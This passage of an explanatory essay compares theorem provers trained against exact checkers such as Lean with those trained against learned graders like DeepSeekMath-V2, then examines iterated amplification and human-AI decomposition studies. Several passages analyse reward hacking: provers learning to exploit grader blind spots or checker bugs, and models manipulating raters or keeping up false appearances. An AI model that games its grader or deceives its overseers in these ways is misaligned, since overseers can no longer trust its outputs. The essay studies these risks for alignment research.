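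For the Lean provers, success was a reliable label but failure was a doubtful one. The reverse is true for DeepSeekMath-V2, where a confirmed fault is fairly good evidence that a proof is wrong, but a score of 1 only means that repeated readings found no fault. If the grader never notices a certain kind of error, the procedure will label proofs with that error as correct and train the grader to keep accepting them.

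### Competition results

For competition problems, the final model both wrote and graded the proofs. It started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof. In every round it took the 64 proofs with the best average scores, paired each with eight analyses, preferably ones that reported faults, and wrote a revised proof for each pair. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 gradings, or after 16 rounds.

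A full run therefore produces more than 8,000 proofs for one problem. If each gets 64 analyses, as the stopping rule suggests, the model also grades proofs over half a million times. Shao and colleagues report these sample counts, not processor hours, so the compute is hard to compare with AlphaProof's two to three days per problem.

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
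| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on one more | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The two olympiad scores are at gold-medal level. The Putnam score is 118 out of 120, and the best human contestant got 90. Mathematical experts graded the highest-scoring proof of each problem, but the paper reports no official marking by the contests. All three contests ended before the paper appeared, whereas DeepMind had fixed AlphaProof's settings before the 2024 olympiad problems came out.

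Seed-Prover, which writes proofs in Lean, also solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems. So at this level, training against a learned grader could match a system with an exact checker.

Some of the other results are weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own grader judged them. On 91 problems at about the level of China's national high-school league, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every subject, as judged by a majority vote of eight gradings. The comparison favours DeepSeekMath-V2 because it was the only one of the three trained to satisfy this grader. The same objection applies to the finding that repeated revision improves proofs of the 31 problems on the 2024 olympiad shortlist.

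Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of the fully solved contest problems passed all 64 gradings, and that the model typically identified the real faults in its other proofs. This is encouraging, but the model fully solved only 20 problems across the three contests. If one in ten of the proofs that passed all 64 gradings were wrong, there would still be a 12% chance that all 20 were correct.

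### Where people come in

People had to use their judgement at six points. The table shows what Lean would have done instead.

| Stage | What people did | With Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring guide | Decided what counts as a fatal error, a minor one or an omitted detail | Lean's logic sets the rules |
| First training data | Scored proofs | Lean accepts or rejects each proof |
| Meta-verification | Scored the grader's analyses | Not needed |
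| Later training data | Scored new proofs with help from the grader, until the last two rounds | Lean accepts or rejects each proof |
| Automatic scores | Compared them with expert judgement | Not needed |
| Contest results | Graded the final proofs | Lean checks the proofs, and people check the formal statements |

Even in the last two rounds, the models that gave the scores had learned grading from experts, so they could miss any kinds of error the experts had missed. Human judges seldom report doubts about their verdicts. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of model-written proofs with human verdicts, they marked fewer than 3% of the proofs as uncertain.

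Using Lean would also have discarded some information. DeepSeek's grader gives a proof with one small gap a score of 0.5, but Lean rejects it just as it rejects nonsense. Partial credit lets a weak prover learn from problems it can't yet fully solve.

### How often graders accept bad proofs

The main text of the DeepSeekMath-V2 paper does not report how often its grader accepts flawed proofs. Some of the closest figures come from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), which compares expert scores with those of ProofGrader, a grader built on OpenAI's o3 model. ProofGrader scored 10.8% of solutions more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. Not all of the 10.8% are false acceptances, because a score can be too high and still fall short of full marks.

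ProofGrader made such errors on 28.9% of o3's solutions, compared with 23.3% and 16.9% for those of two other models. A grader may therefore be more likely to miss mistakes of the kind it would make itself. This matters for DeepSeekMath-V2, where a single model ends up both writing and grading the proofs.

The researchers also read 50 solutions on which ProofGrader was badly wrong. It often treated a fatal gap as a missing detail and gave partial credit to a proof whose whole method had failed. It also scored sophisticated but incorrect arguments too highly. A prover trained against such a grader could earn reward by making bad proofs look more sophisticated.

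*QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of model graders on university mathematics, includes a more extreme case. The problem asked for a proof of a false statement, and some models made up algebra to prove it. For example, they claimed that K[x, y], the ring of polynomials in two variables over a field K, is a principal ideal domain, meaning every ideal has a single generator. The ideal generated by x and y is a standard counterexample. Nearly every leading model, when used as a grader, gave these proofs 0.9 out of 1.

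On another problem with a false claim, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview also gave 0.9 to a solution that correctly identified the mistake, deducting marks because the problem had asked for a proof. These examples were selected, so they don't give a general error rate. But they show that false statements could do much more damage here than in AlphaProof's training, where Lean accepted only disproofs of them.

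Graders may face harder tests once provers learn what graders overlook. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) developed a method for generating flawed proofs designed to fool graders. They say that checking olympiad proofs still relies mainly on experts, which is expensive at scale.

Research problems are harder still to grade. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at ten such problems and acknowledged that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. After experts commented, OpenAI considered at least five attempts likely to be correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

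In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, with Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them, and it revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

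## Iterated amplification: the same loop without an external reward

DeepSeek could train a grader because experts can tell a good proof from a bad one, even if it takes them a while. For some tasks, nobody can tell good work from bad. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of designing a complicated transit system. No single person can design the whole system or judge someone else's design, so a grader would have no expert scores to learn from.

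Iterated amplification is for tasks like these. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method and tries it on five small puzzles. The idea is that a person who can't judge a whole transit design can still divide the question into smaller ones, have copies of the model in training answer them, and combine the answers.

Christiano and colleagues want a training signal that comes from human judgement at every step, with no fixed score for the model to exploit. They want this because, they warn, a model trained to maximize what users report may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings. Passengers' satisfaction with a transit system is a measurable reward that carries this risk. The long-term health of real transit systems would be a fair test, but each new result takes about ten years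 to arrive, much longer than satisfaction ratings.

### One round of the transit question

Write H for the overseer, X for the current model, and Amplify(H, X) for H working with several copies of X. Suppose the question Q is which of two transit designs is better. H asks a copy of X a subquestion Q₁ and gets an answer A₁, then asks Q₂, and so on. After k subquestions, H gives an overall answer A. This is the amplification step, and its record is

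τ = (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q_k, A_k, A).

The next step is distillation, which trains the model to answer Q with A directly, without the subquestions. After training on many such pairs, the new model takes the place of the old one:

Xₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Xₙ)).

Christiano and colleagues sketch how the transit question might divide. A shortened version is:

```
Which of the two designs is better?
   Which is more useful?
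      Which routes or groups of users does each serve badly?
      How many people will use each one?
      How long are the waits, and how often will it be out of service?
   Which costs more?
      What did comparable projects cost to build?
      What will maintenance cost over time?
      How much do costs now matter compared with costs later?
   What could go wrong with each?
```

H splits a question only one level down. To compare the designs, H asks which is more useful, and X has to answer without splitting that question further. X can do this only if it has already trained on similar questions, which H answered by asking about routes, passenger numbers and waiting times.

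Training therefore has to begin with questions that H can answer without help. OpenAI gives the example of network security, where a person can't manage the defence of a large network but can say whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. At first X answers at random, which is useless to H. X then learns to copy the answers H gives alone to simple questions. H uses X's help to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns to copy those answers too.

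If every question splits into five, a question six levels up depends on 15,625 of the smallest questions. Nobody has to work through them all, because each round reuses what X learned in earlier rounds. Christiano and colleagues say that, if all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H. But it may not reason as the team would, because training discards the subquestions and leaves the model free to find shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, since solving the parts of a problem separately is often very inefficient. The disadvantage is that the model's direct answer includes no steps for a person to read.

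H also has to make value judgements when combining the answers. For example, a cheaper design may leave one district with poor service, and H has to decide whether the saving is worth it. Christiano and colleagues hope X will learn to make these judgements from H's answers while it learns to forecast costs and passenger numbers.

This would take a lot of H's time, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate H. It trains on the transcripts to predict which subquestion H would ask next and what final answer H would give. Most of the training data for X then comes from Amplify(H′, X). H′ needs far fewer examples than X because it learns only how to split questions and combine answers. H still has to supply new transcripts throughout training, because X's answers change as it improves and H′ has to learn how H would respond to them.

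### How the authors compare it with AlphaGo Zero

Christiano and colleagues call their method very similar to expert iteration, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. In all of them, a network learns to reproduce the results of a slower process that uses the network. Christiano and colleagues also compare these methods to dynamic programming, in which a program solves small cases, stores the answers in a table, and looks them up when it solves larger cases. Here a neural network replaces the table, so it can also answer questions whose answers were never stored.

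Christiano and colleagues say the key difference is that iterated amplification has no external objective. AlphaGo Zero searches for winning moves, and the rules of Go define winning. In iterated amplification, the only definition of a good answer is whatever H's way of splitting questions and combining answers produces. They add that with an outside measure of quality, nobody would need a person to propose a decomposition, because an AI could search for whatever scored best.

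OpenAI also says that expert iteration strengthens an existing training signal, whereas iterated amplification builds one from scratch. This is slightly exaggerated, since people still have to answer the smallest questions correctly. Above that level, errors can last much longer than in AlphaGo Zero. If AlphaGo Zero's network overrates a position, later losses from that position will lower its estimate. If X overestimates how many people will use a new line and H doesn't notice, the estimate becomes part of an answer that the next model learns to copy, and no later result corrects it.

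### Five puzzles and a scripted overseer

It wasn't obvious that a model could learn from answers that depend on its own earlier answers. To test this, Christiano and colleagues trained a model on five puzzles that a computer can solve exactly, without showing it the solutions. They replaced the human overseer with a short program that splits each question by a fixed rule.

One puzzle involves a permutation σ, a rule that sends each of up to 64 items to a new place. The question is where an item ends up after k applications of the rule. Suppose σ sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, and 2 to 7, and the question is where 1 ends up after four applications. The script asks X where 1 ends up after two and gets the answer 5. It then asks where 5 ends up after two, gets 7, and gives 7 as its answer. The general rule is

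σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)),

with one extra application of σ if the number is odd.

The script can look up a single application of σ and always gets the correct result, so it can answer questions about two or three applications without X. X learns those answers, which lets the script answer questions about four to seven applications, and so on up to 63. Without a trained model, following the rule down to single applications would take 63 look-ups for the hardest questions, and the number roughly doubles with each level.

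The other puzzles work in a similar way. The last column gives the number of times the researchers consulted the script during training.

| Puzzle | Question | How the script splits it | Uses of the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k moves? | Asks about half the moves, twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Looks up the definition and asks for the values of the variables in it | 6,000 |
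| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of linked points containing x? | Asks for a point on the way to the labelled one, then asks about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a network? | Asks for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs matching a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*0? | Replaces the first \* with 0 and then with 1, and adds the two answers | 10,000 |

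X was a small Transformer, the type of network used in modern language models. It saw all the facts of a puzzle at once, while H′ saw only questions and answers. Training started with puzzles of size 8 and moved up towards 64. The size increased whenever X matched at least 85% of its training targets. Those targets came from Amplify(H′, X), so the decision to increase the size didn't use the true answers either.

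For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of model by supervised learning, with the true answers as targets. Iterated amplification solved all five puzzles and was at worst modestly slower. It took about twice as much computation per question, because Amplify(H′, X) had to generate the targets. They achieved their goal, which was only to match supervised learning with less information.

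Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas iterated amplification consulted the script at most 24,000 times. Doing the script's job would have been a lot of work for a person, but not an impossible amount. H′ learned the splitting rule from these examples and then generated training data in bulk, so the model itself learned from many more examples than the script provided.

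### How errors carry over from level to level

An answer about 32 applications of σ depends on two answers about 16, which depend on four about 8. Suppose X learns each level with 99% accuracy and copies every error in its targets. Its accuracy would be 99% at the lowest level, about 97% at the next, and 73% at the fifth. Christiano and colleagues found that Amplify(H′, X) was slightly less accurate at each level than X was one level below, since it needs several correct answers from X. X in turn was always less accurate than Amplify(H′, X), which it was learning to imitate.

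The losses were small enough for X to learn the puzzle almost as quickly as it did from the true answers. But this training would not correct a mistake in the splitting rule, so if the script had always miscounted by one, X would have learned the same error.

For the shortest-path puzzle, the script also checked and compared answers. To find the first step from x towards y, it took one suggestion from X and another from either X or a random choice among the neighbours of x. It looked up whether each suggestion was next to x and discarded any that wasn't. If both passed, it used X to estimate which was closer to y and kept that one. This is a small search, guided by X's own estimates and partly checked against known facts. The script could also return a question mark if the answers were inconsistent or inconclusive.

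### What the script left out

The experiments replaced the person with a program, so they did not test the part of the proposal that is hardest to believe. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real problems, or whether a model could learn the messy way they would do it. OpenAI said in 2018 that it planned to use human overseers later.

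The script's rules are also theorems, so if X's two answers about σᵏ are correct, the script's answer about σ²ᵏ must be correct too. Lean gives a similar guarantee when it checks that the claims in one of DeepSeek-Prover's outlines together imply the theorem. In the transit example, by contrast, H could reach the wrong conclusion even if every subquestion had an accurate answer, by forgetting about construction noise or giving too much weight to cost.

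The puzzles ultimately break down into facts that the script can look up. Some of the smallest transit questions can also be answered by looking up a fact, such as what a finished line cost to build. Others, such as how many people would switch from driving, have no known answer, so a person would have to estimate.

The researchers also used their knowledge of the splitting rules to choose training questions so that every subquestion the script might ask would come up reasonably often. But a human overseer may ask about anything from interest rates to the width of a platform, and X will give poor answers to questions unlike those it trained on. Christiano and colleagues leave it to the system's designer to choose a broad enough range of questions.

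Finally, the script has no wishes or values, so the experiment could measure only whether the answers were right. It couldn't test whether the method achieves its main aim, which is to produce a model that is very capable and still does what its overseer wants.

### Three assumptions

Here, a system is aligned if it tries to do what its user wants, even if it makes mistakes. For iterated amplification to produce a model that is aligned and highly capable, at least three things have to be true, and they may not be enough.

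**Amplification preserves alignment.** There must be a reliable way to use many copies of an aligned model together without creating a system that pursues some other goal. The hope is that if each copy handles its small task as a well-meaning human assistant would, the whole system will be well-meaning too.

A large system has many chances to go wrong. If 1,000 copies each have a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful, and the chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Giving every subquestion to three copies and taking the majority answer would cut that risk to about 0.3%. But the copies are identical, so a question that misleads one will probably mislead all three, and the vote won't help. The system as a whole could also cause harm even if every copy behaves well, just as a company can do harm that none of its employees intended.

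**Distillation preserves alignment.** It must be possible to train a much faster model that behaves as an aligned overseer would, without acquiring other goals or losing anything important that the overseer values. In each round, the overseer with its many assistants should be more capable than the model it is training, which should make the model easier to supervise. But training compares the two only on the training questions, so a model could match the overseer on all of those and behave differently on others.

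In the 2018 experiment, X imitated the answers from amplification. Christiano and colleagues expected that many important applications would instead learn a reward function from Amplify(H, X) and train X to maximize it. That might produce a more capable model, but it would also reward X for answers that score well without being good, as DeepSeek's learned grader could do with its prover.

Iterated amplification assumes that at least some human experts can reach arbitrarily high capability at a task by applying amplification repeatedly. This in turn assumes that there is a threshold of general ability and that some people are above it. A person above the threshold could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, given unlimited time and memory and assistants about as intelligent as themselves.

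Christiano and colleagues argue for the weaker claim that a person can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy. Even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, their answers are still worth learning from. The copies can also work one after another, so the task doesn't have to divide into parts that can be done at the same time. Human organizations often outperform individuals even though employees have careers to protect and conflicting interests to manage, and the copies have neither problem.

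But the gains also have to continue round after round. An organization can be more capable than any of its members and still be unable to do some things, however many people it hires. Some problems may require one mind to hold all the relevant information at once. Finding the central idea of a proof could be one of them, since it may not divide into parts that are easier than the whole.

Even when a problem can be divided into subtasks, combining the answers can be hard. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it is unclear whether iterated amplification and related proposals would work for open-ended research tasks, because the subtasks still require judgement and existing methods cannot combine answers that are uncertain and depend on one another.

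HyperTree Proof Search had the same difficulty with related subgoals, but at worst it wasted a search, because Lean still had to accept the finished proof. H has no such protection. Suppose one copy of X is 80% sure that enough people will use the new line, and another is 80% sure that fares will cover its running costs. H can't work out the chance that both are right from these answers alone, because it is 64% if the forecasts are independent but could be as high as 80% if both depend on the same estimate of the city's growth.

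### Splitting questions with real people

Two studies from 2026 tested a form of decomposition in which a model splits the question and combines the answers, while people handle the parts where the model's confidence is low. This reverses the roles that Christiano and colleagues proposed. Neither study trained a model on the combined answers, so they cover only a variant of amplification.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and people recruited online. The model split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them, and rated its confidence in each answer. Any subtask with a rating below 0.8 went to a person, which happened for about a fifth of them. GPT-5-mini then put together a final answer. The researchers tried this on 191 questions on which the model had been least confident, and compared the results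 with those of people working alone:

| Type of question | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Comprehension of long texts (QuALITY) | +25 points |
| Expert-level exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | +18 points |
| Finding facts (FACTS Search) | +10 points |
| Detecting deception (three datasets) | none |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −42 points |

The numbers are rough. For example, only about 15 of the 191 questions came from GPQA Diamond, so a few answers can change that score a lot. The participants also weren't experts, so subtasks in graduate-level science may have been beyond them.

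The failure on deception is more informative because Xu and colleagues found out how it happened. The task was to decide whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. If the conversation was about gardening, GPT-5-mini produced subtasks about the gardening advice, and none of them were about the AI's behaviour. People could therefore get every subtask right without considering whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. A human overseer might not make this mistake, but could easily leave out something else that matters.

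Shi, Christ and colleagues tried to prevent this in a follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), by having the model explain why each subtask was relevant to the overall question. The model, this time one of Google's Gemini models, could also split unresolved subtasks further. The study covered 3,957 questions, most related to overseeing AI, and took the most common answer from a group of people, usually three, for each question.

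Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%. People's accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the questions that Gemini, working alone, got right, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions it got wrong. The overall figure still rose because Gemini was right about 63% of the time. The share of all questions on which people would have corrected Gemini fell from 13% to about 8%.

Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so they don't prove that the assistance caused the change. The way people used the assistance is a plausible explanation for the change. On one dataset, about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in answers for 96% of the subtasks, so in most sessions people only reviewed its answers.

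In iterated amplification, the overseer H would choose the subquestions, which might encourage more independent thought. But H still has to rely on the model X's answers, especially in later rounds, when the questions are too big for H to check alone. If H accepts a wrong answer from X, the next model trains on a conclusion that includes the error.

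## What an exact checker makes possible, and what it leaves hard

The provers rarely train on wrong proofs, because Lean and Metamath accept almost none. A judge that accepted one wrong proof in a hundred would be nearly as good on easy problems but almost useless on hard ones.

### The arithmetic of false acceptances

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a problem is correct, and e the chance that the judge accepts a wrong attempt. Assume that the judge accepts every correct attempt. Out of N attempts, it accepts about pN correct proofs and (1 − p)eN wrong ones, so the share of accepted proofs that are correct is

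p / (p + (1 − p)e).

| Chance that an attempt is correct (p) | e = 1% | e = 0.01% | e = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 50% | 100% |

In the bottom row, 10,000 attempts produce one correct proof on average. A judge with e = 1% accepts that proof along with about 100 wrong ones. The judge is as accurate as it was on easier problems, but it now receives far fewer correct proofs and just as many wrong ones. When e roughly equals p, about half the accepted proofs are wrong, so a useful judge needs an error rate well below the prover's success rate.

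The problems with the lowest p are also the ones a prover can learn the most from. Another proof of an easy theorem adds little to the training data, but the first proof of a hard one may contain a step that the model has rarely produced. With an imperfect judge, such proofs are mixed in with wrong ones.

### What wrong proofs do to the next round

The effect on training depends on whether the judge's errors follow a pattern. Suppose each new model reproduces the accepted proofs of the previous round in the same proportions. If the judge errs at random and has a 1% chance of accepting any wrong attempt, the odds of a correct attempt improve a hundredfold every round. Starting from p = 0.01%, the share of correct attempts rises to about 1%, then 50%, then 99%. Random errors only delay learning, provided the model makes enough attempts for some correct proofs to turn up.

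Now suppose the judge always accepts one trick, such as citing a theorem that doesn't exist, and 1% of the wrong attempts use it. The first round gives the same result, with about 99 wrong proofs accepted for every correct one. But the accepted wrong proofs all use the trick, so the next model uses it 99% of the time and the judge accepts everything the model writes. The judge's error rate on wrong proofs rises from 1% to 100%, and later rounds can't favour the remaining correct proofs.

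Experiments with other kinds of checker broadly agree. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may stop its progress or make it collapse. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that a model learning to program reached a peak score of 0.892 when its checker accepted a random 5% of wrong programs, and 0.878 when it accepted a random half. Most settings in that paper had only one training run.

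*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tests checker errors that do follow a pattern. The checker accepted any number within a range around the right answer, and its error rate rose to nearly 100% during training. The researchers then removed the half of this range on one side of the right answer. The checker now accepted fewer different wrong answers, but the trained models did worse, apparently because they learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

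People have found faults in Lean, so its error rate isn't exactly zero either. A fault that attempts would almost never trigger by chance does little harm in the first calculation, but a prover in training may learn to trigger it, as Evariste did with its rounding errors.

### What the provers gain from it

**Provers can learn from problems without solutions.** OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and DeepSeek all gave their provers statements to practise on without proofs. They still had to start with a model that could prove something, which they got by training on existing formal proofs. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (Burton, 2026) tested the base version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, before fine-tuning, with 64 attempts at each miniF2F test problem. The model solved none of them and often just wrote `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

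**Developers can try as often as they like.** DeepSeek made 65,536 attempts at each miniF2F problem with its first prover. If every attempt at a problem were wrong, a judge that accepts 1% of incorrect proofs would accept about 655 of them. With an exact checker, more attempts can only increase the chance of finding a real proof, so developers can use spare computing power to find more proofs.

**With an exact checker, the judge's ability does not limit the prover.** Lean can check a proof that no mathematician could have found, whereas a learned grader has to improve as the prover does. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model-based judge caught most wrong answers at first, but only a small share once the answering model became stronger.

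**Users can check the result.** The program that selects the training data also checks the final proof, so a user doesn't have to trust the model or know how it was trained. If training has gone badly, the usual result is a theorem without a proof, which is much less harmful than a false theorem that everyone believes. (The user still has to trust the checker and the formal statement.)

### When every attempt fails

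An exact checker can't supply a correct proof if the model doesn't write one. If each attempt independently has probability p of being correct, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.01% and k = 64, this is about 99.4%, and when every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that problem in ordinary expert iteration. It would need about 6,900 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. A judge that accepts a wrong proof with probability e = 1% would accept at least one in about 47% of such batches, so it would provide a training signal much more often, but that signal would nearly always be false.

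Dong and Ma (2025) report in *STP* that expert iteration quickly stops improving because correct proofs are so scarce. The obvious remedy is to make more attempts, but this takes a lot of compute, because a problem with a tenth of the success rate needs about ten times as many. Wu and colleagues started by giving each problem at most 50 seconds and later raised the limit to an hour. After the main rounds, they used their critic to rate the unsolved problems and continued only with the half that looked easiest. Even so, nearly all their processor time went on problems that stayed unsolved.

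Easier problems can greatly reduce the number of attempts a prover needs. Suppose a proof has two halves, and the model independently gets each right 1% of the time. It gets the whole proof right 0.01% of the time, so 64 attempts have about a 0.6% chance of finding it. If Lean can check the halves separately, 64 attempts at each have about a 22% chance of finding both. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 uses outlines to get this effect. AlphaProof's problem variants and OpenAI's inequalities of graded difficulty also let a prover practise on problems it can already sometimes solve. Splitting a proof doesn't help if the outline is bad or one half contains all the difficulty.

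A developer can also select problems by how often the model solves them. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a training set that keeps only the statements a model proved in one to four of eight attempts, which left about 3,800 statements for one of the models. This saves computing time, but it leaves out the hard problems instead of making them learnable.

Dong and Ma instead train a second model, the conjecturer, to propose new statements. *Bourbaki* (2025), a paper on another prover, describes its target as statements just beyond the prover's current ability, so the statements can change as the prover improves. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) proves that in a simplified version of this scheme, the number of theorems the prover knows grows exponentially. The proof assumes that the theorems are connected well enough for the prover to get from one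 to the next. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that in practice the conjectures tend to concentrate on a few topics, even when the starting statements are varied.

Failed proofs may also be useful. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, use Lean's error messages to find the first tactic that fails. In a rejected proof, the tactics before that point get one score and the rest get another, so the model can learn from a theorem even if all its attempts fail. In their best comparison, with 64 attempts per problem, the share of miniF2F test problems solved rose from 56.7% to 59.2%, or about six problems. The gain may be small because a valid step isn't necessarily useful. For example, Lean would accept a step that reduces 3 + 2 = 5 to proving 3 + 2 = 17 and 17 = 5.

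### New abilities, or rare successes made common?

Training with a checker clearly makes provers succeed more often, but researchers disagree about whether it also lets them prove theorems they couldn't prove before. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues argued that this kind of reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. Their experiments didn't use formal proofs, so *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) tested the claim in Lean.

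One study took the version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 that had been through supervised training but not reinforcement learning, and trained it with GRPO on 9,600 theorems, making 32 attempts at each. On 200 other theorems, the trained model did much better than the original when both had up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse when both had several hundred.

To find out why, He and colleagues ranked the accepted proofs of each training theorem by how likely the original model was to write them. Training usually made the most likely proofs even more likely, but it almost never did so for the rarest. Rare proofs matter most when the model makes many attempts. Suppose training raises the model's success rate on a theorem by a fifth. If the rate was 1 in 2, 512 attempts would have found a proof anyway, but if it was 1 in 512, the chance of finding one in that many attempts rises from 63% to 70%.

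He and colleagues therefore changed the reward. The most likely accepted proof in a group earned 0.75, the least likely earned almost 1, and rejected proofs still earned nothing. They also increased the penalty for moving away from the original model. These changes improved results with many attempts but made them slightly worse with one or two. During training, the model trained with ordinary GRPO solved 7,860 of the 9,600 theorems, and the best version with the new reward solved 8,065. The original model would have solved 7,707. The loss of rare proofs is therefore partly a fault of the training method, not an unavoidable result of learning from a checker.

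New abilities were also hard to find in this experiment because most of the training theorems came from the set that Wu and colleagues' prover had already solved, and the model saw each only once. DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning did better in He and colleagues' tests. On the 200 theorems, the resulting model led the supervised model by 6.5 points with 32 attempts and still led by 4.4 with 128.

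Burton found a similar narrowing in DeepSeek's trained model. It solved 42 of miniF2F's 244 test problems with 32 attempts per problem, and the same 42 with 64. For nearly half the problems, all 64 attempts began with the same tactic. When Burton forced the model to vary its openings, it solved 60. Repeated sampling can therefore miss proofs that a model is able to write, so even scores based on many attempts are an imperfect measure of what it can do.

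Burton concludes that reinforcement learning created the model's ability to prove theorems, because the base model had none. But this comparison skips the supervised stage. In tests by He and colleagues, the model scored 47% with 32 attempts after that stage and 49% after reinforcement learning. Burton measured 17% after reinforcement learning. Something in Burton's setup probably held the model back, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Goedel-Prover, which was trained without reinforcement learning, also gained nothing in Burton's tests when the number of attempts rose from 16 to 32.

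Some evidence that models gain new abilities comes from mathematics problems where a program checks only the final answer. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts. During reinforcement learning, the model became able to solve some of these, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total number of solvable problems fell and hid the gains.

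They then trained only on problems that the model had just failed all eight times it tried. Every attempt got a negative reward, so training made those wrong answers less likely and other answers more likely. On difficult tests, the trained model solved more problems within 256 attempts than the original model did. A model can therefore learn even when every attempt fails. Expert iteration can't do this because it trains only on successes. Standard GRPO can't either, because it compares attempts within a group, and here they all get the same reward.

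Failing 256 times doesn't show that a model can't solve a problem. With a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, the chance of 256 failures in a row is 60%. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a review, notes that standard training can't produce outputs whose initial probability is exactly zero. But a language model gives almost every text a tiny probability, so this limit excludes very little in principle. The practical question is whether training can make a model often write proofs that the original would hardly ever have written.

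*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can help a model solve problems it almost never solved before, by improving the steps it already sometimes gets right. Suppose a proof needs ten independent steps. If the model gets each step right half the time, it completes about one proof in 1,000. At 90% per step, it completes about 35%. The model can learn each step from easier theorems, so it doesn't have to find the full proof first. Preliminary evidence from Lean suggests that training also changes how a prover combines steps. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning, 56% of the proofs written by a later version of Goedel-Prover had parts of similar size, compared with 51% in its earlier training data. This shows a change in the proofs' structure, but not necessarily in which theorems the model can prove.

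*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that the answer depends on how close a problem is to the limit of the model's ability. The provers' results fit this view. A short run on theorems already within reach mainly makes success more reliable. Over many rounds, with problems at every level of difficulty, OpenAI's prover reached inequalities that repeated sampling never solved, and AlphaProof reached scores that its earlier versions couldn't match even with far more search. Making rare successes common can lead to new abilities, because each round makes slightly harder proofs likely enough to find.

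### What acceptance doesn't measure

Lean checks only that a proof is valid, so a proof it accepts may explain nothing. Wu and colleagues found that some of their prover's accepted proofs were badly formed and full of irrelevant steps, so they kept searching for shorter ones to train on. Length is easy to measure, but a short proof can also be obscure. AlphaProof's two-line olympiad solution, for example, uses a list of cubes without explaining where it came from.

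A written explanation doesn't solve this, because Lean doesn't check it. *Lean-STaR* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trained a prover to write a thought in English before each tactic, and in one example the proof is valid even though a thought contains a calculation error. If training rewards only proofs that Lean accepts, such a thought gets the same reward as a correct one.

Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is worth proving. A prover could fill a library with correct sums of particular numbers, and Lean would accept every one. This matters most when a model chooses its own problems. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* proposes a way to choose conjectures that are as varied as possible, which could reduce the clustering on a few topics, though a varied collection can still be dull. AlphaProof Nexus avoided this problem by working on conjectures that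 mathematicians had already collected, most of them because someone wanted to know the answer.

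## Which assumptions of iterated amplification the provers test

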